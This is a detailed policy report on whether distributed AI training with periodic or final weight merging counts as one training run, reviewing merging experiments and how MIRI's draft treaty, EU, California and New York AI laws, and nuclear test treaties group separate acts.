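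But much of the damage in the Llama experiment came from how the sites merged. He and colleagues then let the interval vary with the state of training and adjusted the outer update to match. Although the sites now merged 49 times instead of 65, the loss came within 0.3% of data-parallel training and the programming score recovered to 23%. The result was similar when they trained a model with 215 million weights from scratch: the penalty was 2.2% with 73 merges, compared with 2.9% for standard DiLoCo with 100. An inspector who knew only how often two developers merged could therefore misjudge whose model had lost more capability.

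### How far the measurements reach

The longest fixed interval between merges in these experiments is 2,000 steps, on models with 150 million weights. No published pretraining experiment seems to have used a longer one, apart from runs that merge only once. For bigger models, the longest published intervals are 500 steps at 1.1 billion weights, 100 at 10 billion and 30 at 72 billion.

He and colleagues tested one rule under which the interval grows as the learning rate falls. It merged only 41 times in 50,000 steps, or once every 1,220 steps on average, so its last intervals must have been longer. The penalty was 5.7%. Another schedule with growing intervals merged 100 times and had a penalty of 5.4%. Both used plain averaging without momentum, which seems to account for most of the penalty. Cutting the number of merges by more than half added little.

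Daily merges in the ten-site example would lie well outside the tested range. Each site performs 10^22 FLOP a day. With 10^11 weights and a million tokens per step, a step takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, so each site would run nearly 17,000 steps between merges. Even with four million tokens per step, it would run more than 4,000, twice the longest interval anyone has tried.

The number of merges may be a better guide to lost capability than the number of steps between them. Theory, such as Stich's proof for bowl-shaped losses, suggests that longer runs can use longer intervals. A 90-day run has 90 merges if it merges daily and about 13 if it merges weekly. At the longest interval, Khaled and colleagues' small models merged 12 times and kept around 40% of the pooling gain. It is not known whether a model six hundred times larger would do better or worse with the same number of merges.

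### A slope without a bend

None of the experiments found an interval between merges at which the damage to the model jumps from almost none to severe, though a law could make good use of one. In the model-merging experiments with eight sites, loss rises in nearly a straight line, by 0.02 to 0.03 for every 100 steps added to the interval. Plotted against the number of times the interval doubles, the same results would appear to bend upwards at about 60 steps, but only because each doubling adds more steps than the one before.

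Khaled and colleagues' best results follow a flatter curve. Perplexity rises by 0.1 to 0.3 each time the number of steps between merges doubles, from 50 to 2,000, so each extra 100 steps matters less. Their results for plain averaging hardly change between 250 and 2,000 steps. The shape of the curve depends on the outer update and the size of the run, but the change is gradual in each case. If a treaty put its cutoff at 500 steps, a developer could move from 499 to 501 and end up with practically the same model.

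## What does one merge at the end of training gain?

The developer with ten sites could comply with any cutoff by training the copies separately for all 90 days and averaging them once. Experiments with repeated merging are a poor guide to how well this would work, because every merge brings the copies back to the same point. Copies that train alone for months can drift so far apart that averaging them no longer works. A single merge has matched data-parallel training in some experiments, but in others it has turned several good models into one that does little better than guessing. The result depends heavily on how much training the copies shared before they separated.

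### Why two good models can have a bad average

A tiny network shows how this happens. Suppose it has to output a number without its sign, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. It has two units, each of which multiplies the input by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. The network then adds the two outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, the first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones, so the answer is always right. Swapping the weights swaps the units' roles and gives the same answers. But averaging these two networks gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

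A real network has thousands of units that could swap roles in this way, so copies that start from different random weights will almost certainly end up with the roles distributed differently. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such models need their units matched before merging.

Researchers often picture a model's possible weights as a landscape in which height is the model's error. Good models lie in valleys, and averaging the weights of two gives the point halfway along the straight line between them. If the error stays about level along that line, the two models have linear mode connectivity. If a ridge separates them, the average may land on top of it and have a higher error than either model.

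Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when such ridges appear. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same images in different random orders. Then they measured the error at 30 points on the line between the copies and calculated

barrier = (highest error on the line) − (average error of the two copies)

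They counted a rise in error of less than two percentage points as no barrier. When the copies separated at the start of training, with identical random weights, error at the weights between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network but the smallest. The smallest network classified handwritten digits, as did the small networks that McMahan and colleagues trained from a shared random start and averaged successfully.

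The barrier disappeared if the copies separated later, after 1.5% of training for one network, 3% for another, and 16% and 20% for two larger ones. Separating later also gives copies less time to drift apart, but that doesn't seem to explain the result. When Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of two networks for a full-length run after the split, the barriers were the same as before. Early training apparently determines which valley a network will end up in.

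Language models show the same pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained models from different random starts on 200 million tokens. A single model with 300 million weights averaged 58% on three tests. Averaging the weights of two models gave a model that scored 35%, close to guessing, so the merge destroyed almost all of what they had learned. An ensemble of five models, which averages their outputs instead of their weights, scored 63%.

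Starting from identical random weights is not enough for a merge to work either. In *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022), averaging copies that had the same random weights but were trained separately from the start produced a model with a perplexity in the thousands, compared with 16 to 20 for ordinary models of the same sizes. So if the ten sites begin from scratch on day 1 and merge on day 90, the merged model will probably be useless.

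### What averaging can cancel

Suppose the copies do end up in the same valley. For simpler problems with a single bowl-shaped valley, statisticians have worked out how much one-shot averaging gains. Say that m sites each estimate one weight from their own data. Site i misses the ideal value by b + eᵢ, where b is a bias that all the sites share and eᵢ is random error with variance s². The average of the sites misses by b plus the average of the random errors, so its expected squared error is

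b² + s²/m

Adding sites shrinks the random part towards zero but does not change b². Training on the pooled data would reduce both, because bias usually shrinks when an estimate uses more data. *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning* (2014) proves that, to a close approximation, the average of estimates from m machines has m times the bias of a single estimate from all the data.

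With b² = 1 and s² = 9 at a single site, the expected squared errors are:

| Sites | Averaged once | Trained on the pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Most of the gain from merging comes from the first ten sites, and the next ninety add little. *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization* (2012) found in simulations that as a fixed amount of data was split among more machines, the accuracy lost to splitting kept growing.

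How soon the bias dominates depends on how much data each site has. Tepavčević, Jakovetić and Savić (2026), in *One-shot Distributed Learning via Weighted Averaging with Server-side Information*, show that if the bias is inversely proportional to the amount of data per site, averaging keeps pace with pooled training as long as the number of sites grows no faster than the number of examples at each. Ten sites with billions of examples each would be well within that limit on the number of sites. But *Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method* (2013) constructs nearly flat bowls in which the bias dominates however much data each machine has, so averaging helps very little.

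When ten copies of a language model each stop at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, their shared error probably includes whatever takes more training than that to learn. *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of formula to language models and also concludes that averaging cannot remove an error that all the copies make.

### Fine-tuning

A single merge works best in fine-tuning, which moves the weights only slightly from a starting point already well inside one low-loss region. *Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging several models fine-tuned from the same starting point can approach the accuracy of an ensemble, while taking only as much compute to run as one model.

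That method combined models that developers would have trained anyway to compare settings. In *lo-fi*, Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) instead split one fine-tuning job among four machines. Each machine trained its own copy of an image classifier without communicating with the others, and the researchers averaged the four copies' weights at the end. One machine's model classified 85.66% of test images correctly, the averaged model 86.00%, and a model produced by data-parallel training on the same total number of images 85.96%. For a larger classifier, the figures were 86.76%, 87.10% and 87.12%.

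A single merge thus gave nearly all the benefit of pooling the machines, but that benefit was only about a third of a percentage point. Using more than four machines did not improve results further on ordinary test images. Language models with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights, trained on four and eight machines, also performed almost as well as with data-parallel training. Wortsman and colleagues add that the separate machines needed more data to overtake the data-parallel result in some experiments, including those with language models.

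By 2024 researchers had tried this on much larger language models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning*, compared one merge at the end with repeated merges, keeping the total amount of training the same. Models with more than a billion weights did about equally well either way, and a 13-billion-weight Llama model did slightly better with one merge. Small networks did worse. Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on how far apart the two procedures can end up. Leaving out the learning rates, it is

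L × τ × (steps per site) × (number of sites) × (size of the starting weights)

where L measures how quickly the gradients change as the weights move, and τ is how far the weights move relative to their starting size. Fine-tuning a big model keeps L, τ and the number of steps small. Pretraining from scratch involves far more steps and much larger changes, so these results offer little reassurance about 90 days of it.

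Even in fine-tuning, whether merging works depends on what the copies learn. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (January 2026) reported that merging models fine-tuned on different languages worked about as well as training one model on all of them. *MeMo* (May 2026) reported a failure with two copies of a 14-billion-weight model, each trained to memorise a different part of a collection of stories. Another model, which answered questions by consulting the merged copies, got 15.8% right, compared with 26.9% when it consulted a single copy trained on the whole collection.

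Simple arithmetic may explain the difference. A plain average of ten copies keeps only a tenth of each copy's change to the weights. If all ten made similar changes, the tenths add up to the whole, but if only one copy learned some fact, only a tenth of that change survives. MeMo used a more elaborate merging method and still lost much of what the copies had learned.

### Pretraining

The closest early experiment to the ten sites is Branch-Train-Merge. Li and colleagues first trained one model on mixed text, then made eight copies and trained each on a different kind of text, such as court opinions or web pages. They kept the total computation equal to that of a data-parallel run, and in the main experiments spent half of it before the split. These are the perplexities at 1.3 billion weights, on the kinds of text used in training:

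| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | 14.2 |
| Plain average of the eight copies | 18.0 |
| Average weighted separately for each kind of text | 13.4 |
| Ensemble of the eight copies | 13.0 |

The weighted average beat data-parallel training, but it is a different model for each kind of text, because the weights given to the copies depend on the text. A developer who wanted one general model would have to use something like the plain average, which was clearly worse than data-parallel training.

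Giving every copy the same mix of text did not solve this when Li and colleagues tried it. Their ensemble of eight copies, each trained on a random share of the data, had a perplexity of 17.4. They suspect that the copies made the same mistakes, which neither an ensemble nor an average can correct.

The amount of training before the split made a large difference, and averaging worked best when the copies separated after 60% to 70% of the total computation. For the smallest model, with 125 million weights, performance on unfamiliar kinds of text kept improving until the shared part of training reached about 60%. At 350 million weights, about 40% was enough. The evidence has an important gap, since it doesn't show whether the necessary share keeps falling in much larger models.

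Since then, developers have mostly used single merges late in training. One example is OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the main run is followed by a shorter stage called mid-training, in which the developers switch to more specialised data and lower the learning rate to zero. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) confirms that the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights are merges of several mid-training runs. For the 7-billion version, 4 trillion tokens of shared training were followed by three separate runs of 50 billion tokens each, so the shared training made up over 96% of all the tokens.

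Kim and colleagues' averages failed completely when the models had different random starts, but averaging worked much better when they continued training copies of a Llama model with three billion weights on mathematical text. The original model scored 24.3% on three mathematics tests. The average of two copies scored 38.9%, of four 41.0% and of eight 41.3%. The averaged models did slightly better than ensembles of the same copies, but doubling the computation from four copies to eight added only 0.3 points, much as the theory of one-shot averaging would suggest.

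Huang and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group ran the most direct test so far. They took a partly trained model that uses 1.3 billion of its 7.9 billion weights for each token, and ran several mid-training branches from it with different data orders or settings. They left out any branch whose training loss was more than 1% worse than the standard run's. Their method, Trajectory Soup, averages the best few snapshots from each branch and then averages the branches.

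| Method | Total mid-training tokens | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| One run, best snapshots averaged | 600 billion | 68.55 |
| Three branches, final weights averaged | 600 billion | 68.43 |
| Three branches, Trajectory Soup | 600 billion | 68.72 |
| Three branches, final weights averaged | 1.8 trillion | 68.67 |
| Three branches, Trajectory Soup | 1.8 trillion | 68.96 |

With the same number of tokens, three separate branches did about as well as one long run. Tripling the tokens then added only a fraction of a point. Going from two full-length branches to five raised the score from 68.79 to 69.08, with each new branch adding less. One reason a single merge compares so well here is that a longer run's scores levelled off and eventually fell. So we can't tell from Huang and colleagues' results whether a merge can replace pooled computation earlier in pretraining, when more computation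 still makes a large difference.

Many other reports of merging in pretraining involve a single run rather than separate copies. *Extra-Merge* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to average successive snapshots from that run. For example, the language model A.X K2 is an average of its last six snapshots, which span only about 8 billion tokens, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). This averaging reduces noise in the final weights but doesn't pool computation from other sites.

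### Joining copies instead of averaging them

A developer who wants to keep what each copy learned can also avoid averaging. An ensemble keeps every copy intact but has to run several models for each answer. A mixture-of-experts model usually takes less compute to run. It contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router, which chooses a few of them for each token. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) builds such a model from copies trained separately, each on its own kind of data.

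*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) compared averaging with joining. The starting model had seven billion weights and had trained on one trillion tokens of public web text. Separate copies then each trained on 50 billion tokens of mathematics, code or educational text.

| Model | Average over all tests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model before the split | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Mathematics copy alone | 42.5 | 50.4 |
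| Plain average of the copies | 39.6 | 17.5 |
| Ensemble of the copies | 43.4 | 21.2 |
| FlexOlmo, experts joined | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Joint training, same FLOP | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Joint training, twice the FLOP | 51.5 | 53.4 |

The plain average scored lower than the mathematics copy alone and lost most of that copy's skill at mathematics. FlexOlmo's joined model kept that skill and did better overall than a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly with the same computation. However, that mixture-of-experts model was trained on only half as much data. A version trained on all the data, with twice the computation, clearly beat FlexOlmo.

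*Train Separately, Merge Together* (April 2026) likewise explained that it used a mixture of experts because averaging fails when models have diverged substantially, for example after mid-training on different subjects.

Joining takes more preparation than averaging. In FlexOlmo, each expert trains alongside a frozen copy of the public model, so that all the experts learn to work with that same model. Without this step and final tuning of the router, the joined model scored 38.8, lower than the model made by plain averaging. Branch-Train-MiX needs further joint training after combining the copies. Joining also produces a bigger model. The full FlexOlmo model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion for each token, while the original had seven billion.

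Distillation can replace a collection of models with a single model of ordinary size, by training a new model on text that the others generate. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight into one model with 300 million weights, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Distillation works even when the models started from different random weights. But the new model trained on 33 billion tokens, about ten times as many as one of their normal runs, whereas averaging takes hardly any computation.

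In *Mixture of Training* (2026), each site trains a different slice of the model's layers rather than a copy of the whole model, and the developers stack the slices into one model with 1.3 billion weights. A treaty that defined merging as averaging weights would not cover any of these methods.

### How much could the ten sites recover?

The need for shared training limits how much a developer can gain from one final merge. Suppose the developer first trains a common model and then copies it to the ten sites. To keep every copy under the treaty's cap, its whole history, including the shared part, must stay at 9 × 10^23 FLOP. (How a rule should count a shared base is a separate problem.) If a fraction f of the pooled compute P comes before the split, each copy's history is

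fP + (1 − f)P/10 = 9 × 10^23

With f = 0, P is 9 × 10^24, or nine times the cap, but the average of the copies is probably worthless. With f = 0.4, which was enough for the 350-million-weight models in Branch-Train-Merge, P falls to about 2 × 10^24. With f = 0.6, P is 1.4 × 10^24, so even a merge that recovered all of the pooled compute would exceed the cap by just 40%.

The image classifier results suggest a much smaller shared part of training. If the copies only needed to share the first 20% of their own training, the pooled compute would still be 7.4 × 10^24. But Frankle and colleagues showed only that such copies can be averaged without harm, not that the average is as good as a model trained on the pooled compute. The plain averages in Branch-Train-Merge fell well short of that, even after the copies shared half the computation.

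So a single merge can recover nearly all of the modest gain from pooling in fine-tuning and late mid-training, but apparently none of it in pretraining from scratch. No published experiment seems to have tested the cases in between by splitting a large language model early in pretraining, training the copies on the same mix of text, and comparing their average with both a single copy and a data-parallel run. Each branch in Trajectory Soup used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what each of the ten sites would use.

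## How do current AI laws and draft treaties define a run?

An official applying MIRI's draft treaty must decide where a training run begins and ends. Laws in the European Union, California and New York instead attach duties to a model according to the computation used to train it, so an official there can start from the finished weights and add up the computation used to produce them. This difference largely determines how each text would apply to the ten sites.

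### One process or ten

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's draft on the website If Anyone Builds It, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based methods or other forms of search or learning. The definition doesn't mention where the chips are or who owns them. Whether the ten-site case counts as one run depends on the meaning of "process", which the draft doesn't define.

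If the sites merge at every step, they are carrying out one process on any sensible reading.

The inspector still has the better argument if the sites merge their weights daily. The shared weights last for all 90 days, while each site replaces its own copy with the merged one every evening, so no site has a process of its own that lasts longer than a day. If the developer uses DiLoCo, the outer update is itself an optimizer step on the shared weights. The developer can reply that for nearly all of the 90 days, ten separate processes were each optimizing a different set of weights.

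The inspector can also point to the draft's list of examples, which includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". In these searches, a developer trains many models with different settings and usually keeps the best one. The models typically exchange nothing. If such a search is a single training run, then ten copies that will later be averaged together should be one too. But the list may only show which activities count as training, not how to add them up. Scher and colleagues describe the aim as limiting the scale of training, measured in "total training FLOP". This slightly favours the inspector, although calculating a total still requires deciding which training to include.

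A single merge after day 90 is much harder to classify. Until the merge, the ten sites are doing what ten unconnected developers with the same starting weights might do. Only the plan to average the results connects them, and the definition doesn't mention plans.

An inspector would gain little by calling the averaging itself a training run, because it takes far too little computation to reach any of the draft's thresholds. A plain average also hardly qualifies as search or learning, since it changes the weights but uses no data or gradients and tries no alternatives. A merge that tests many mixtures of the copies and keeps the best would qualify, but it too would fall far below the thresholds. To find a violation, the inspector would have to add the computation that produced the ten copies, and nothing in the definition counts the computation behind a run's starting weights toward that run.

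Under the draft, unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

### Training that resumes after a merge

The draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, meaning any training run after a model's pre-training. If the ten sites merge on day 45 and again on day 90, one could argue that the first merge completed the pre-training of a new model and that each site's subsequent training is a post-training run. Each site performs 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP between the two merges, so all ten would be over the limit.

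This reading catches the developer who merges twice, but it gives strange results for other intervals. Each site performs 10^22 FLOP a day, so the pieces get smaller as the merges get closer together:

| Interval between merges | FLOP per site between merges | Result if every merge starts a new post-training run |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 4.5 × 10^23 | Banned |
| 10 days | 10^23 | Allowed with approval, exactly at the limit |
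| 1 day | 10^22 | Allowed with approval |
| 12 hours | 5 × 10^21 | Allowed without approval |

The more closely the sites' work resembled ordinary data-parallel training, the less the treaty would restrict it. If the sites merged their results at every step, each step would count as a separate run, and the cap would have no effect.

The draft defines pre-training as the run that first teaches a model general patterns from large datasets, "prior to any task- or domain-specific adaptation". On a better reading, then, sites that keep training on the same mix of general text after a merge are still pre-training, because they haven't begun that adaptation. This reading avoids the strange results, but it leaves open the original question of whether the sites are carrying out one pre-training run or ten.

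Developers might be able to evade the draft's post-training limit by splitting up the work. The draft treats any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Ten sites could each fine-tune such a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the limit, and average the results once. Together they would use nine times the limit. Single merges also work best in fine-tuning. Even a developer with one site could try to split the work by fine-tuning a model several times in a row, because the draft doesn't specify what has to happen before a second post-training run begins.

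### What the treaty's inspectors could do anyway

A developer could not just choose the most convenient reading of "run". In the website version, an International Superintelligence Agency would review runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance. Countries would have to send it all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and its staff would get supervised access to the data. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked.

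Code for daily merges would show, before training began, that the ten sites were connected. A single final merge might not appear in the code, because the developer could write the averaging program later, and a run that small does not have to be reported.

The agency could also ask for copies of the weights during training. If these showed worrying abilities, it could pause "a training run or class of training runs", so it could stop all ten sites without first deciding how many runs they counted as. Scher and colleagues also propose that inspectors check that runs of this size use only approved methods, and the approved list could leave out merging.

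The agency's technical staff may propose changes to the treaty's technical definitions, and its director can change the FLOP thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk. The parties could therefore correct the definition of a run after the first dispute. But by then they would be arguing about a particular developer, and each government would already know which wording would suit it.

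### Clusters that work together

The draft deals with distributed training more directly where it defines hardware. Its term for the clusters that countries must declare, those with more computing power than 16 H100s, is "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same cluster if any of these is true:

- they are physically in the same place;
- the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
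- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The last test sets no minimum connection speed or synchronization frequency. It depends on whether the chips are doing a job together, so machines that exchange weights once a week over a slow connection can meet it, just as machines that exchange gradients at every step can. It less clearly covers machines that have no contact until training is over. If somebody carries the finished weights to another computer on a hard drive, those machines were arguably never networked.

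This makes little difference for the ten sites, since each is already a covered cluster by itself. The test matters more for sites with 16 chips or fewer, which escape monitoring unless inspectors can link them to one another. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 conference paper, warns that developers could use distributed training to evade rules based on cluster size.

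MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) proposed an amendment to make the ban on unregistered distributed training easier to enforce. According to MIRI, the phrase about performing workloads together already made such training illegal. But if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger, and the inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise.

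The amended definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Some chips have more memory than an H100 for the same computing power, so an unmonitored site can now hold fewer of them. MIRI estimates that with this change, secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. Inspectors can check the memory of the chips they find without having to prove what the chips were used for.

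The amendment does not change the definition of a training run. A cluster's boundaries determine which chips a country has to declare, but the work those chips do is not necessarily all part of one run, because a data centre can host a hundred unrelated projects.

The hardware rules may even help the developer. They forbid countries from splitting up or reassigning chips so that a cluster is no longer covered. The article on training limits has no matching rule against splitting a run. The developer's lawyer could argue that the drafters knew how to prohibit splitting and did so only for chips.

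### The European count follows the weights

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, in paragraphs 118 to 122, what counts toward the EU AI Act's cumulative total of training compute. The document's own cross-references number these paragraphs three lower.

As a general rule, a developer should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Paragraph 121 applies this rule to models made by combining weights, for example by merging or averaging them, so the total includes the compute used to train those weights. The ten sites therefore count as 9 × 10^24 FLOP whether they merge at every step, once a day or only after day 90.

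That total is 10% below the EU threshold of 10^25, so the additional duties for the most powerful models would not automatically apply. They would apply with twelve such sites, which would bring the total to 1.08 × 10^25. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer who reported 9 × 10^24 could be above or below the threshold.

The guidelines also help establish when the duties begin. Developers should estimate cumulative training compute before the main training run starts and track it afterwards. A developer who plans to average twelve copies should include all twelve in the first estimate and notify the Commission within two weeks. If the developer does not decide to merge the copies until day 90, the two weeks start when it becomes known that the combined model will pass the threshold.

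The Commission added the reference to averaging during drafting. Its April 2025 consultation paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, already counted the computation used to train "smaller models" that a developer combines into a larger one. It gave a mixture of experts as its example and didn't mention merging or averaging weights. The paper also proposed treating models from separate large pre-training runs as distinct models, which might have suited a developer with ten sites. The final guidelines drop that test. They define a model broadly because merging and distillation make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins.

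The guidelines don't expressly state that an early stage of training shared by the ten copies counts only once. Suppose the shared stage took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and each copy then added 10^23. Counting each operation once gives 6 × 10^24, but adding up the ten copies' full histories gives 5.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The first method is more natural, since the guidelines count the computation that went into the model, and the developer ran the shared stage only once.

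It is also unclear whether a developer must count the computation for copies that it trains but leaves out of the average, as the Trajectory Soup experiments did with weak branches. Paragraph 121 covers only the weights that the developer combines, but paragraph 120 is stricter about synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to make the selection. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to rejected copies.

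Distillation gets very different treatment. Under paragraph 122, a developer need not count the computation that trained the "parent" models from which a new model learns. Suppose that, instead of averaging the ten copies, the developer has them write 1.5 × 10^12 tokens of text and trains an eleventh model of the same size on it. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, a third of what training on it takes. The official total is then

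9 × 10^23 (training the new model) + 3 × 10^23 (generating the text) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 9 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the ten parent models is exempt from the count. If it were included, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. The legal result therefore depends heavily on how the developer combines the copies, but not on how often it merges them.

These guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a developer who ignored paragraph 121 would take a considerable risk.

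The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect in July 2026. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no amendment that affects how developers count computation. The summary gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, dates them to 18 July 2025.

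### "The original training run" in American law

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the ten sites would be far below its threshold. Its wording would matter if each site were a hundred times larger. Each would then use 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and together they would use 9 × 10^26, which is over it.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the compute total to include "the original training run" and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The law doesn't define a training run or mention merging.

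If the sites merge their copies at every step or once a day, it is natural to treat their work as one original run. If they merge only once, at the end, the developer could call one site's copy the preceding model and the merge a modification of it. The total would then be 9 × 10^25 plus the computation for the modification. If only the averaging counted as modification, the model would stay under the threshold. But the developer used the other nine copies to modify the first, so a regulator could reasonably include the computation that trained them.

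The regulator probably has the stronger case. The basic definition is based on how much computing power was used to train the model, and all ten sites contributed to the averaged model's weights. The sentence about the original run and later modifications lists what the total "shall include", which doesn't rule out anything else. Still, California has nothing as explicit as the EU's paragraph on averaging.

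Intentions also count under SB 53, which covers a developer who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that planned the final merge from the start could therefore have duties long before day 90. A regulator would need evidence of the plan, perhaps from internal messages or how the company divided the data.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it.

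New York's RAISE Act, as amended, now uses nearly the same definition. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments removed an earlier provision on distillation. Like the EU, New York therefore has no special rule that covers a distilled model because of its parent model.

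New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as printed in January, defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If the ten sites belonged to ten different companies that agreed to train copies and merge them, the companies could therefore count as a single developer. SB 53's definitions don't include this phrase. It mentions affiliates only when adding up a developer's revenue.

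President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the first American threshold. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but did not explain how to count several runs. It also covered large computing clusters, but only if the machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, so sites in different cities could not count as one cluster, however often they synchronized.

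### Which texts would add up the ten sites

None of these texts uses merging frequency as a test. The closest criteria are the connection speeds in MIRI's draft and the executive order, which measure how fast a network can carry data, not how often the sites use it.

The table shows whether each text would count the sites' computation together, assuming all the sites belong to one developer. The last column compares the sites' total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the text's main threshold.

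| Text | What it counts | Merge at every step | Merge once a day | One merge after day 90 | Total compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Each training run | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Nine times the limit |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | Each model | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10% below |
| California's SB 53 | Each model | Yes | Yes | Probably | 91% below |
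| New York's RAISE Act | Each model | Yes | Yes | Probably | 91% below |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Each model | Yes | Probably | Unclear | 91% below |

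## How have other treaties and laws decided when several acts count as one?

Diplomats and regulators have used time to decide whether several acts count as one. Two nuclear treaties group explosions that happen within seconds or less of one another. American rules on selling securities, handling cash and altering factories use periods from one day to three years. All these rules depend on the size of an act, so people have a reason to split a large act into several small ones.

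### Nuclear explosions

The closest parallel to a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974. It bans underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT. A country could try to get around this limit by setting off several explosives at nearly the same moment and calling each one a separate test. The treaty's 1990 Protocol therefore counts two or more explosions at a test site as one test if they all take place within a circle two kilometres across and within a total of 0.1 second. The yield of that test is the sum of their yields.

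The two countries wrote a different definition for explosions outside their weapons test sites. Engineers had studied using nuclear charges for peaceful work such as digging canals, where a long row of them might go off in sequence. The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) defines a "group explosion" as two or more explosions, each no more than five seconds after the one before. Straight lines of no more than 40 kilometres each must also be able to connect all the explosion points.

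The Protocol limits the total span of a test, from the first explosion to the last. The 1976 treaty limits only the gap between successive explosions, which can lead to different results. Suppose a country sets off three 60-kiloton explosions at one spot, 0.06 seconds apart. Each gap is under 0.1 second, but the total span is 0.12 seconds. Under the Protocol, the three can't form a single test, and any two of them add up to a lawful 120 kilotons. If the Protocol instead allowed a gap of 0.1 second between successive explosions, all three would be one test of 180 kilotons, which is over the cap.

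A limit on the total span also leaves some doubt about where to start counting. If the third explosion were 100 kilotons, the second explosion would make a lawful total of 120 kilotons when paired with the first, but an unlawful 160 when paired with the third.

A limit on successive gaps avoids that problem but lets a chain grow indefinitely. Thirteen explosions five seconds apart last a minute and still form one group. If each is also 40 kilometres from the next, the group can be 480 kilometres long. The negotiators limited a group's total yield rather than its duration, capping it at 1.5 megatons, ten times the cap on a single explosion.

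| | Weapon tests (1990 Protocol) | Peaceful explosions (1976 treaty) |
|---|---|---|
| What the time limit applies to | First explosion to last | Each explosion to the next |
| Time limit | 0.1 second | 5 seconds |
| Distance limit | A circle 2 km across | 40 km for each connecting line |
| Longest possible group | 0.1 second | No limit in time |
| How to stay outside the definition | Make the whole series last longer | Make every gap longer |
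| Cap on combined yield | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons, or 1.5 megatons if the other country can measure each explosion |

The 1976 treaty doesn't explain the choice of five seconds, but its last condition suggests a reason. A group may exceed 150 kilotons only if the other country can identify each explosion and determine its yield. The negotiators seem to have worried less about total energy than about somebody hiding one very large explosion among smaller ones.

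They backed this up with detailed procedures. For any explosion above 35 kilotons, a country must give notice at least 180 days before it starts placing the explosives. If the other country decides to measure the yield on site, it must also receive the planned intervals between explosions, accurate to 0.1 second. For groups of explosions above 150 kilotons, the other country may set up a temporary network of seismic stations to count them.

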